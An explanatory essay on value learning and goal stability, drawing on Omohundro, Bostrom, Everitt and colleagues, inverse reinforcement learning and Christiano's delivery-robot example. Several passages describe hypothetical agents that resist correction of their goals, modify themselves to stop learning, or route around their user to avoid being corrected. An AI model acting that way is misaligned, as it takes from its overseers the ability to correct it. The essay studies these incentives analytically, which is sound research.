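# Goal stability and exploration: must an AI agent act in the world to learn values?

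## The question and the terms it needs

Value learning is an approach to building AI systems in which the system learns what people value from evidence, instead of having its designers write the values in by hand. Take a household robot on its first day in a new home. It can cook and clean, but it has not yet learned what its owner wants, including whether the chipped mug by the sink is junk or a keepsake. It may never find out if she forbids it to try anything, but if she lets it try anything, it may throw away the mug, and after months of adjusting to what happens in the house it may come to pursue something other than what she bought it for. Some researchers hold that a machine can learn human values only by asking, trying and interacting. Others would rather keep a powerful system from acting at all, as in Scientist AI, a proposed design that would only explain and predict.

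### Agents, policies and reward functions

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error. An *agent* is a system that takes actions in an environment. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes it, the agent chooses an action at every step and receives an observation and a number, the *reward*. The agent's *history* is the sequence of its actions, observations and rewards so far, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose the next action from that history.

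Under this definition, the policy takes the whole history as its input, so an agent can behave quite differently in its second year than in its first while following the same policy. Learning is therefore different from self-change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about standard learning algorithms, whose responses to a given situation change with experience while the rule governing those changes stays the same.

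A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or course of events, and so defines what counts as doing well. Philosophers and economists usually call this a utility function, and the two terms are interchangeable here. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the value of a future reward is multiplied by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 now, and the highest total any agent can expect is 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

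A video game shows the reward on the screen as points, but the robot has no such display for what its owner values. It sees only what she says, what she does, and how she reacts when it moves the sofa. Value learning has to infer something like her reward function from this evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, is one family of methods for doing so.

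### Exploration

*Exploration* means taking an action for what it may reveal rather than because it looks best now. The standard toy case is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, called arms. Suppose the left arm pays one coin on 50% of pulls and the right arm on 80%, but the agent doesn't know either rate. It tries each arm once, then always pulls the arm with the higher average payout so far.

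The probability that the left arm pays on its trial pull and the right arm does not is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Their averages are then 1 and 0. That one coin keeps the left arm's average above 0 however badly it does afterwards, and the right arm's average stays at exactly 0 because the agent never pulls it again. So in at least one start out of ten (other unlucky openings add to the figure), the agent settles permanently on the worse arm and loses an average of 0.3 coins a pull, or 300 coins in a thousand pulls. More pulls don't correct the mistake, because they only give the agent information about the left arm.

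A crude fix is for the agent to choose an arm at random on one pull in ten. Half of those random pulls go to the right arm, about 50 in the first thousand, which is plenty to reveal that it pays better. But the agent keeps pulling the left arm 5% of the time even after learning this, and so loses about 15 coins per thousand pulls.

According to Leike, exploration gives up rewards that the agent could have now, and it is dangerous because it may lead into *traps*, situations from which the agent cannot recover. A bandit has no traps, since the worst pull costs a coin and the next pull starts afresh, but a house has many, including the shredder. The robot's feedback can also be harder to interpret. The bandit player can count its coins, but a robot that tries a new way of arranging the kitchen may get no response and have to decide what the silence means.

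### Three meanings of goal stability

An agent has *goal stability* if what it pursues does not change as it learns and acts. Writers apply the idea to three things that do not always occur together: an objective that the designers fix, the agent's tendency to protect its own goals, and a trained disposition that outlasts further training.

A fixed objective is the simplest of these. Bostrom (2012) describes one in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he imagines designers skilled enough to build a system that "stably pursues a particular goal set by the programmers". A system with a fixed objective can still learn about values. If the robot's objective is to do whatever its owner values, its beliefs about what she values can change while the objective stays the same. If the objective is to keep the surfaces clear, the robot can learn all about the mug and still pursue clear surfaces.

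Self-protection is a stronger matter, because here the agent itself acts to keep its goals as they are. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that almost all sufficiently capable systems would guard their utility functions against modification, and Bostrom restated the argument under the name of goal-content integrity. Set out step by step, it goes like this:

1. The agent has a final goal, one that it pursues for its own sake, and the goal concerns the future.
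2. What the agent does later depends on which goals it has later.
3. So its present goal is more likely to come about if it still has that goal later.
4. The agent can foresee this, including the effects of changes to its own software.
5. It judges possible futures by the goal it has now.
6. So it has a reason, now, to prevent changes to its final goals.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. The altered agent would work against its old goal rather than just neglect it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds a chess robot that would resist having checkers written into its utility function, since it would then play less chess. The argument applies only to final goals. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will constantly drop and replace its subgoals as it learns better ways to achieve its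 final goals.

Everitt and colleagues turned the reasoning into theorems, which show how much self-protection depends on foreseeing the effects of self-change and judging them by present goals. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent that scores each future by the utility function it will have by then types the command, because it expects the maximum total. An agent whose forecasts leave out the effects of self-change is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident. An agent that foresees the effects and scores the future by its present function leaves the bug alone, because its later self would be content with any move and would win fewer games. On this account, only the third design leads to self-protection, and intelligence alone does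 not. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result by assuming that an agent changes itself only for a strict gain, an assumption Everitt and colleagues did not need.

Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers got the initial utility function wrong, a self-protecting agent will resist their correction. If the agent learns values by rewriting its utility function as evidence comes in, it will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns. Since random exploration usually lowers expected utility, it may also modify itself to stop exploring. The obvious repair, if designers can build it, is the one described above, in which the utility function stays fixed and only the agent's beliefs about what its owner values change.

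Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent may change a final goal to win the trust of partners, because other parties have preferences about its goals, because it has a final goal about what its own goals should be, or because part of its utility function takes too many resources to store. Omohundro adds that a system under duress, such as the threat of shutdown, may accept altered goals to save some of its old ones.

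Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, go further and deny that rationality requires goal preservation. They argue that an agent is irrational about means only if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, and an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it. This may be right about rationality in general, but it does not apply to the design for which Everitt and colleagues proved their theorem. That agent evaluates changing its goal beforehand, while it still has the old goal, and finds the change worse than the alternative. A different gap seems to me more serious for predicting behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies it in the parallel argument about self-preservation, where something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. The same is true of goal preservation. A robot that wants clear surfaces,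 and also wants its owner to have the last word on its goals, has a reason to keep the first goal and a reason to let her change it.

A disposition is stable in a third sense if it survives further training. This sense fits today's language models better than a fixed objective or self-protection does, because training leaves them with dispositions. Their developers do not write a reward function into the finished model, and whether a given model defends its goals has to be tested by experiment. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which most American Democrats give one answer and most Republicans another. They trained eleven copies of one model, each on a different mix of the two parties' majority answers. Among the copies' answers that matched either party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0% in one copy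 to 99% in another. The researchers then tried to undo these leanings with more training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, brought all eleven copies back to an even split once the samples were roughly balanced. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to rate a chosen answer above a rejected one, left the copies close to where they had started when the data were balanced, and the most slanted copies needed a clear majority of opposing opinions. For some starting points, no mixture of data restored the balance when the training sequence included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores answers sampled from the model itself.

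*Value Drifts* (2025) reports a compatible pattern in which supervised fine-tuning sets a model's stances early and later preference optimisation changes them little. Multiple-choice opinions are a weak proxy for goals, but they do persist, and this does not require an agent that foresees a change and resists it. A trained value's survival through retraining is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of self-protection.

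### Four degrees of contact with the world

The claim that an agent must "interact" to learn doesn't specify how much interaction it needs. At the low end, the robot only reads records, such as the owner's old messages, shopping lists and photographs, and changes nothing in the house. Leike treats this passive setting, in which a system learns to predict a sequence that it does not influence, separately from the problem of acting. Asking questions lets the robot choose what to find out, which records do not, and raise cases that have never come up. But a question is already a small action, because it takes the owner's time and its wording can influence her answer. At the next level, the robot acts under supervision, while the owner watches and can veto or correct what it does. At the high end, the robot acts freely, and nobody is there to catch a mistake before it takes effect.

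Along this scale, the agent gains control over the situations that supply its evidence, and people lose the chance to catch errors in time. These changes need not happen at the same rate. The agent gains much of this control with its first well-chosen question, while the worst of the danger arrives only when supervision ends. An argument that some contact is necessary therefore does not by itself justify free action, so it matters which degree of contact the argument supports.

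### Knowing what people value and caring about it

An agent can know what people value and give it no weight. This point is usually stated as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could pair almost any final goal with almost any degree of intelligence, high or low. Bostrom draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but the thesis does not depend on that view. It requires only that an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs might otherwise move it to do. Bostrom claims only that these combinations are possible, and he leaves open how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) draws the practical conclusion that designers who want beneficial goals will have to build them in, because greater intelligence will not supply them.

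Suppose the robot's reward function counts clear surfaces and nothing else. It might learn from the owner's diary what the mug means to her, and so wait until she is away to throw it out. This robot would get full marks on a test of how well it predicts human judgements. A robot that cares about its owner's good but lacks knowledge is no safer, because it will shred her tax return if it mistakes it for rubbish.

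### Why acting might be necessary, and what it might cost

Three separate claims lie behind the view that an AI system must act to learn values.

The *information claim* is that some facts about values cannot be learned from records. The owner may never have faced the choice in question, or she may have faced it and left no record of why she chose as she did. Studying the same records further will not reveal these facts, just as a bandit player learns nothing about the right arm by pulling the left one again.

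The *incentive claim* is that an agent that plans will learn what people value only if its goal gives it a reason to. The strength of that reason can be measured by the *value of information*, which Bostrom defines as the expected value of the best decision made with the information minus that of the best decision made without it. Suppose the papers on the table are rubbish with probability 0.9 and the tax return with probability 0.1, and that for the owner throwing out rubbish is worth 1, throwing out the return −20, and leaving the papers alone 0. A robot that shares her reward function and cannot ask expects 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 from throwing them out, so it leaves them and gets 0. If it can ask first, it throws them out only when they are rubbish and expects 0.9, so the answer is worth 0.9 to it. For the robot that counts clear surfaces, throwing the papers out is best in either case, so the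 answer would not affect its decision and is worth 0 to it. Assistance games, models in which human and machine share a reward function that only the human knows at the start, are an attempt to give every machine the first robot's reason to ask.

The *training claim* is that when developers shape a model with human feedback, people must judge new behaviour that the model itself produces, because a fixed collection of old examples may not include the behaviour that training should lead to. An agent can fail to explore here too. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO gives a weaker training signal when most of the answers sampled from a model agree, because their rewards then differ little. The action in this claim may only be writing an answer for someone to rate, which is far more limited than running a household unsupervised.

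The drawbacks that count against these claims include biased lessons and irreversible harm. An agent that influences its own evidence can end up with the conclusion that suits it. For example, the robot might ask its owner whether it may clear the table as she is rushing out of the door, and take her "fine" for a considered view. Irreversible harm is the trap in the exploration problem, where the agent learns that an action was a mistake only by taking it.

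The remaining drawback concerns how goals change, and it differs for each meaning of goal stability. Experience can alter an objective that the designers meant to fix, further training can weaken a disposition that they wanted to keep, and a self-protecting agent may change too little. Change can also be an improvement. If a robot starts out wanting bare surfaces and comes to want what its owner wants, the owner is better off. An agent that guards its goals as Omohundro describes would resist that change as firmly as it would resist the arsonist.

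## What can be learned about values by watching, asking and trying

The information claim is that records of what people have done leave out some of what a machine would need to know about their values. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, is a good test of this because it tries to extract as much as possible from such records. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the problem for agents that act optimally. Their main difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

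### Why one body of behaviour fits many reward functions

Suppose the robot's owner can work in her study or in her kitchen, and can switch rooms at every step at no cost. The robot sees that she always goes to the kitchen and stays there. It knows the layout of the house, assumes that she acts optimally, and takes her discount factor γ to be 0.9. It wants to find *k*, her reward for a step in the kitchen, and *s*, her reward for a step in the study. It can reason as follows:

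1. If she is in the kitchen and keeps to her habit, she gets *k* at every step, for a total of *k*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*k*.
2. If she is in the study, she gets *s* once and then goes to the kitchen, for a total of *s* + 0.9 × 10*k* = *s* + 9*k*.
3. Whichever room she is in, she could choose the study for the next step, but she chooses the kitchen.
4. Since she acts optimally, the kitchen must be at least as good, so 10*k* ≥ *s* + 9*k*, which simplifies to *k* ≥ *s*.

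So the robot learns only that she likes the kitchen at least as much as the study. The study may be worth nothing to her (*k* = 1, *s* = 0) or nearly as much as the kitchen (*k* = 1, *s* = 0.99), or she may dislike both rooms and the study more (*k* = −1, *s* = −5). Watching her for another year will not narrow this down, because she will keep making the same choice.

Ng and Russell proved a general version of this argument. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it, a policy π is optimal for a list of rewards *R* exactly when, for every alternative action *a*,

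(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the totals that the robot worked out in the first two steps. The table P_π gives the probabilities of where the person will be next if she follows her habit, and P_a gives them if she takes action *a* instead. Each row of the formula is a comparison like *k* ≥ *s*, and any list of rewards that passes all the comparisons explains the behaviour equally well.

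A list of zeros always passes, because the formula becomes 0 ≥ 0. Someone who values nothing has no reason to prefer one course of action to another, so whatever the robot saw her do is optimal for her.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function from the set that makes the observed behaviour look most clearly better than alternative behaviour. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), which deals with behaviour recorded in advance, instead keeps the whole set and postpones the choice. Neither approach adds evidence about which reward function in the set is right.

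Some of the ambiguity is harmless, however. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all of a person's rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change her behaviour in any possible environment. The rescaled rewards are like a price list converted from dollars to cents. No observation can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, so the learner has to assume that the person cares about something, which seems safe for most owners. Ambiguity does damage when reward functions agree in the situations the learner has seen but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. For example, the owner will barely mind the robot closing the kitchen to paint it if the study is worth 0.99 to her, but she will mind a great deal if the study is worth nothing.

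### Mistaking a means for an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with an example of an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes from what she picks. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may prefer the taste of ice cream, and even dislike vegetables, but eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

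Suppose the assistant starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely, and each predicts that Alice will choose vegetables nine times in ten. Seeing her choose vegetables at a hundred dinners will not change the odds, because both explanations predict those choices equally well. Asking "Vegetables or ice cream?" is no better, since she will probably say vegetables under either explanation.

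The assistant needs a case where the two explanations predict different choices. It could offer her ice cream that is as healthy as the vegetables. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, she will still choose them nine times in ten, but if she was eating them for her health, she will choose the ice cream nine times in ten. If she chooses the ice cream once, the probability of the health explanation rises from 50% to 90%. The assistant could also ask what she would choose if both were equally healthy, which doesn't require getting the ice cream and works as long as she knows the answer.

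An old message in which Alice complains about broccoli and her doctor would settle the question without any new contact. The ambiguity theorem therefore gives only limited support to the information claim, because it covers records of behaviour, and people also leave records of their reasons.

Confusing the two explanations can do serious harm. Marklund and colleagues distinguish the reward of a state, which is how good it is in itself, from its *value*, which also includes the rewards expected to follow. Eating vegetables may have low reward but high value. In the paper's main example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches an instrumental state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or go on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward *M* and returns it to the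 common state.

Let ε be 0.01 and *M* be 100. A full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 a step, which is the best the agent can do. Suppose the agent has learned a reward function that is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1. Under this function, staying in the instrumental state earns 5 a step, while going round earns 105/102, or about 1.03. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets −1 a step under the human's real reward function, the worst any policy can do in this example. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens even when only a little value is mixed into the learned reward, provided that *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

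They also show how a machine might pick up such a reward function. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the machine assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people may also judge a clip by what it is likely to lead to. If they do, and the clips are single steps that start from the same state, the machine learns value and treats it as reward, even with unlimited data. This happens because the machine's model of how people choose is wrong, so part of the remedy is a better model, which the machine can get without acting.

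The theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding states are easy to return to. They cite Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on learned rewards in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder to fetch a key, but the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist that keeps asking a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for a minute. It never moves on to longer periods, because a cured patient would bring it no more reward. They also cite a milder case from Knox and colleagues, in which the learned reward measures how good each action is compared with the best one available. In theory, this leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged,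 but agents trained on approximations of that reward did badly.

### Choosing the situations to watch

Offering Alice a new ice cream is a small experiment. Amin and Singh ask how much a learner can find out from unlimited experiments, each time changing the situation and watching what the person does. Their most powerful learner can choose where every action leads from each state in a fixed set.

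Such a learner begins with a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and, for each pair, lets the person stay in one state or move to the other. Her choice shows which state is at least as good as the other. The learner can test all the pairs in a single arrangement, so each round eliminates half the candidates. With 1,000 states, ten rounds find a best state, and another ten find a worst.

The learner then scores the other states against these two, setting the worst at 0 and the best at 1. In each remaining state, it offers the person a choice between staying there for good and taking a gamble that sends her permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best with probability 1 − α. If she takes the gamble at α = 0.5, that state is worth no more than 0.5 to her, and the learner next tries α = 0.75. If she refuses, it tries α = 0.25. Each round halves the range of possible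 scores, so seven rounds fix every score to within 0.01. The total is 27 arrangements for 1,000 states, and in general the number grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is now the permitted error.

So if the learner can change the situation freely, it can recover the whole reward function, apart from the choice of units and the special case of a person who cares about nothing. The proof assumes that the person acts optimally in every arrangement, however strange, that one fixed reward function guides her throughout, and that the learner knows exactly how each arrangement works. The figure of 27 arrangements also understates how much the learner observes, because it sees what she would do from every state, and 27 arrangements of 1,000 states involve about 9,000 separate choices. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to suppose that a learner could change a person's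 environment arbitrarily.

The second learner can only build walls in a maze of 100 squares, which a simulated agent walks through. One square is worth 10 to the agent, five are worth 1, and the rest are worth nothing. The best attempt to infer these rewards from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. A learner that chose each new maze based on what it had already seen reduced the largest error to about 0.27 after 25 mazes. With random mazes, the better of two methods still had an error of about 0.97 after 25, a level the selective learner reached after 16.

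In these experiments the learner changes the setting but never walks through the maze itself; the agent it is studying makes all the choices. Interaction would not have been enough without variety. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that in the assistance game, where human and machine act together and the human can actively correct the machine's uncertainty, the ambiguity remains as long as they share a single environment or task. A passive learner could also benefit from variety if the setting had already changed by accident, for instance if the owner's kitchen flooded last spring and she had to work somewhere else. How far such accidents can replace deliberate experiments is a problem of causal inference, which is covered in the discussion of designs that never act.

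### Choosing the next question

The selective learner chooses mazes by a rule that works just as well for choosing questions. For each maze it could build, it works out what the agent might do under each reward function that is still possible, and how much of the remaining set each response would rule out. The smallest of these amounts is the maze's guaranteed yield. The learner builds the maze with the largest guaranteed yield, watches the agent, removes the reward functions that no longer fit, and repeats the process. In practice there are too many possibilities to check, so Amin and Singh had the program compare ten sampled mazes at a time, using a sample of the remaining reward functions.

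The rule looks only one step ahead, but looking further would not gain very much. An observation rules out at least as many reward functions early on as later, when other observations may already have ruled out some of the same ones. Amin and Singh use this to prove that if the best possible plan is sure to rule out a certain amount in 10 experiments, the one-step rule is sure to rule out 99% of that amount within about 46.

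The robot might have four explanations for why the chipped mug is still by the sink: the owner loves it as a keepsake, she rinses brushes in it, she means to mend it, or she has not got round to throwing it out. If the robot asks "Do you have a use or a plan for this mug?", she will say yes under two of the explanations and no under the other two, so either answer leaves two. If it asks "May I throw it out?", she will say yes only under the last explanation, so a no leaves three. A robot that chooses questions by how many explanations they rule out will ask the first.

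But if the robot only has to decide whether to throw the mug away, the second question is better, because either answer settles the decision. The first could leave the robot unable to tell whether the mug is a keepsake or rubbish. Choosing by value of information, which measures how much an answer improves the decision, therefore leads to the right question here. Ruling out as much as possible makes more sense when the learner wants the reward function for its own sake or for tasks it cannot yet foresee, which are the uses Amin and Singh have in mind. Both rules can identify the best question, but whether a machine has any motive to ask it depends on the machine's goal.

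### What a room already shows

A robot may not need to ask about everything, because a person's house already shows a good deal about them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In their example, Alice tells her household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. She has been walking around the room without breaking the vase, and she probably would have broken it by now if she didn't care about vases.

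Suppose a careless person has a one in ten chance of breaking this vase each day. The vase would have a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of surviving 30 days. If a careful person never breaks it, an unbroken vase after 30 days is about 24 times as likely in her house as in the careless person's. The carpet's condition isn't evidence of whether she likes to walk on it, because it looks the same either way.

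Shah and colleagues' algorithm generalises this reasoning. For a given reward function, it calculates how likely Alice would have been to take each possible path from an earlier state of the room to the present one, assuming that she usually chose well but sometimes made mistakes. It then searches for the reward function that makes the present state most probable. Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms, where the robot combined what it had inferred with its instructions.

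The robot walked round the vase. In another room, it found two apples in a previously empty basket and began to pick more, although its instructions gave it no reward for anything. In a third, a toy train was still running and one of two batteries was gone, so the robot fetched the remaining battery when the train needed it. Two rival methods penalise a robot for changing things or for making states harder to reach, even when Alice wants the change. Robots using these methods also protected the vase, but they did not pick apples, and they let the train stop when the instructions did not mention it.

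Even so, the same ambiguity appeared in the train room. Either a wish for a running train or a dislike of batteries would explain the missing battery, so the algorithm could hardly distinguish them and inferred some of each. In the last room, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. The robot took a route straight through the vase and broke it, while both rival methods kept it intact. The failure depended on the robot having Alice's starting position. Without it, the robot would also have considered starting points from which she might have broken the vase.

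Shah and colleagues describe some of their assumptions as unrealistic. The robot knew exactly how the room worked, and the researchers chose by hand which features of it could matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced a particular skill in simulated physical environments from a single snapshot of an expert at work. This makes the method more practical, but it doesn't help with the distant vase, because the state of a room reflects only the choices its owner has faced, and a robot may face others.

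Corrections are also evidence about values. If the owner pulls the robot's arm away from the shredder or switches the robot off, she probably expects its next action to be worse than doing nothing. But she may switch it off because she has a headache and wants quiet, so the robot has to interpret a switch-off as carefully as a choice of dinner. A machine that never acts can learn from recorded corrections, but only because some other machine or person started to do the wrong thing.

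### People who find out what they like by trying

People often have to learn their own preferences too, though the discussion so far has assumed that only the machine does. Few people can tell whether they will like durian before they taste it, and someone rearranging a desk may try several layouts before one feels right. A robot that treats each layout as a considered preference will infer the wrong preferences from the early ones.

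In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) model this with a slot machine like the one described earlier. The human does not know how well each arm pays. In each round she suggests an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or another. She then sees which arm the robot pulled and how much it paid. The robot sees her suggestions but not the payouts, so it has to infer from her suggestions what she is learning. They try to keep their *regret* low, meaning the difference between what they win and what they would have won by always pulling the best arm.

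If she already knew the payouts and suggested the best arm most often, the robot could pull whichever arm she had suggested most, and the pair's expected regret would stay below a fixed limit however long they played. When a player starts without knowing the payouts, regret keeps growing even with the best strategy, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The same simple robot can do lasting harm to someone who is still learning. Suppose she always suggests the arm with the highest average reward so far, and an unlucky start leads her to favor the worse arm, as it did the bandit player earlier. Once that arm is also her most frequent suggestion, the robot pulls it too, she sees nothing that would change her mind, and the pair stay with it for good. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability in some bandits. They also prove that a different robot can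 avoid it, provided she suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other. This robot occasionally pulls each arm itself, doing so less often over time. She sees the results, her averages become accurate, and the pair settle on the best arm.

How much the robot can help depends on how much the person's suggestions reveal. A person who repeats an arm after it gives a reward and switches at random after it doesn't will do badly alone, because she never stops leaving good arms after an unlucky pull. But each of her suggestions shows the robot whether the last pull gave a reward, so the robot can play as well as if it had seen the rewards. However the person learns, if there are *N* arms and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most *f*, her suggestions must carry at least (1 − *f*) log₂ *N* − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and an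 error rate of 10%, the minimum is 0.8 bits.

Chan and colleagues then trained neural networks to play the robot in simulated games of 50 rounds with four arms. The robot's partner followed one of five standard bandit strategies. A robot trained with its partner's actual strategy raised the reward of four of the five partners and slightly lowered that of the fifth, which was already close to optimal. A robot trained on the assumption that its partner already knew the payouts lowered the reward of four of the five. When the partner usually suggested the best arm so far and occasionally a random one, the robot that allowed for the partner's learning raised total reward by 2.13, and the robot that assumed the partner knew the payouts lowered it by 3.95.

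In one version of the game, the robot moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the human pull. The trained robot first tried all the arms so that the human could see what they paid, then let her choose and watched her, and finally pulled the arm she seemed to favour. The robot never saw a payout, so it learned nothing directly from its early pulls, which were exploration on her behalf.

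In a further test, the robot only watched. It observed five of the human's own pulls and estimated the payout rates. Chan and colleagues scored each estimate by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the true rates, with 0 meaning no better than the robot's starting guess. The robot scored 1.55 when the human knew the rates. When the human was still learning, it scored between 0.02 and 0.95 if it used the right model of how the human learned. If it wrongly assumed that the human already knew the rates, its score was negative for three of the five strategies, meaning that watching made its estimate worse than its starting guess. A passive machine therefore needs a good model of how people learn, and even then it may learn very little from someone who is still finding out what she likes.

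The experiments used only simulated people, who faced payout rates that never changed. The paper's lead author has since come to think the setting may be too simple to be interesting. The author now sees the main contribution as the proof that ignoring a person's learning can leave her permanently stuck, and thinks the work needed a test with real human data. The author also doubts that anyone knows how to build the idea into practical algorithms, and says hardly anyone in AI safety has developed it further. By 2022, developers usually trained models on people's stated preferences without modeling uncertainty about those preferences. But the author still thinks it obvious that people often discover their preferences by experience, and that claim does not depend on the bandit experiments.

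### Who has to act

If the owner already knows the answer, the robot can ask her. She knows whether the mug is a keepsake, and Alice knows whether she would eat ice cream every night if it were good for her. A well-chosen question reveals such facts with less effort than an experiment, and an old message may make even the question unnecessary. An experiment is better when the owner is likely to be wrong about what she would do, as when people say they would use an exercise bike and then don't.

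If the owner doesn't know whether she would like something, the robot can't find out by asking her. She has to try it herself, by tasting the durian or spending a week working in the study. The robot can suggest the trial, put the fruit on the table, or do nothing and watch what she learns. If nine in ten people with her tastes like durian, she probably will too, but she can't know whether she is an exception until she tries it.

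The machine itself has to act to learn how she feels about something that only it does. She may not know whether she wants it to tidy while she is working until it has done so once. A short trial is enough for this, with her in the room and able to stop it. So the information claim holds for some facts about values, and it supports questions, suggestions and supervised trials. These results don't show that a machine must act freely and unwatched to learn what people value.

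Some trials, though, would have consequences too serious to risk. If the owner sells her house to find out whether she would miss it, she cannot simply take it back. A robot can ask her to imagine having sold it, or read what other people wrote after selling theirs, but it will still have to plan without being sure.

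## When an agent has a reason to learn what people value

According to the incentive claim, an agent that plans will learn what people value only if its goal gives it a reason to. Without such a reason, a machine may not ask its owner what they want, even if a single question would be enough to find out. An old result in decision theory describes when an agent has a reason to learn anything.

### Free information and a fixed goal

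Suppose the household robot has to fetch a parcel and has time to visit only one of two depots. It estimates a 60% chance that the parcel is at the north depot and a 40% chance that it is at the south one. Fetching the parcel is worth 1 and returning without it is worth 0. If the robot leaves at once, it goes north, with an expected value of 0.6. If it phones first to find out where the parcel is, it goes to the right depot, with an expected value of 1. The value of information is the difference, 0.4, so the call is worth making if the call itself reduces the expected value by less than that.

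The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. He was not the first to see it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The proof, which *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* sets out before attacking it, goes like this:

1. The agent can choose an act *A* now, or first learn which answer *E* to some question is true and then choose.
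2. If it chooses now, it must pick one act to cover every answer. The best it can expect is max_A Σ_E P(*E*) EU(*A* | *E*), where EU(*A* | *E*) is the expected utility of *A* if *E* is true.
3. If it learns first, it can pick a different act for each answer, and expects Σ_E P(*E*) max_A EU(*A* | *E*).
4. The act it would have picked without the answer is still available after every answer, so the best act in each case is at least as good. The total in step 3 is therefore at least as large as the total in step 2.

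Learning what people value gives the agent a higher total if some possible answer would make its present choice a mistake. If one act is best whatever the answer, the total is the same with or without learning.

The proof assumes that learning the answer changes nothing that matters except the agent's beliefs. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she likes suspense. She can still choose either book after reading a free plot summary, but the summary spoils the crime novel. Similarly, a robot would spoil a surprise party by asking its owner whether she would enjoy one. In other counterexamples, someone has predicted the agent's behaviour and set the payoffs based on that prediction.

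Good's proof also assumes that the agent judges its options by the same utility function before and after it hears the answer. This assumption is safe for a question about depots, but if the question is about what the agent should pursue, whether the assumption holds depends on how the designers have connected the answer to the agent's goal.

### Robots that avoid their own users

In an article on the explanatory website Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a robot that has to deliver an item from a shop. The robot assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting the item at home and 40% to her wanting it at the office. Delivering it to the right place is worth 1, and to the wrong place 0. One route home passes the restaurant where she is having lunch. If she sees the robot heading for the wrong place, she will tell it, and it will believe her.

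Whether the robot takes that route depends on what it maximises. Christiano gives the odds and rewards, and the totals below are calculated from them.

| What the robot maximises | If it avoids her | If it meets her | Change from meeting her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its best guess at her reward function | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| The present weighted average of the candidates | 0.6 | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| Whatever she turns out to want | 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 |

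The first robot treats its best guess, that home is worth 1 and the office 0, as its goal. It scores 1 if it avoids the user and delivers to her home. If it meets her, there is a 40% chance that she will send it to the office, which is worth 0 under its present goal, so it will take any detour around her that lowers its score by less than 0.4. The goal-preservation argument therefore applies to this robot, even though its designers meant it to learn.

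The second robot hedges by valuing delivery to her home at 0.6 and delivery to the office at 0.4. If it meets her, it will deliver to her home with probability 0.6 and to the office with probability 0.4, so it expects a value of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. It loses less by meeting her than the first robot does, but it still avoids her.

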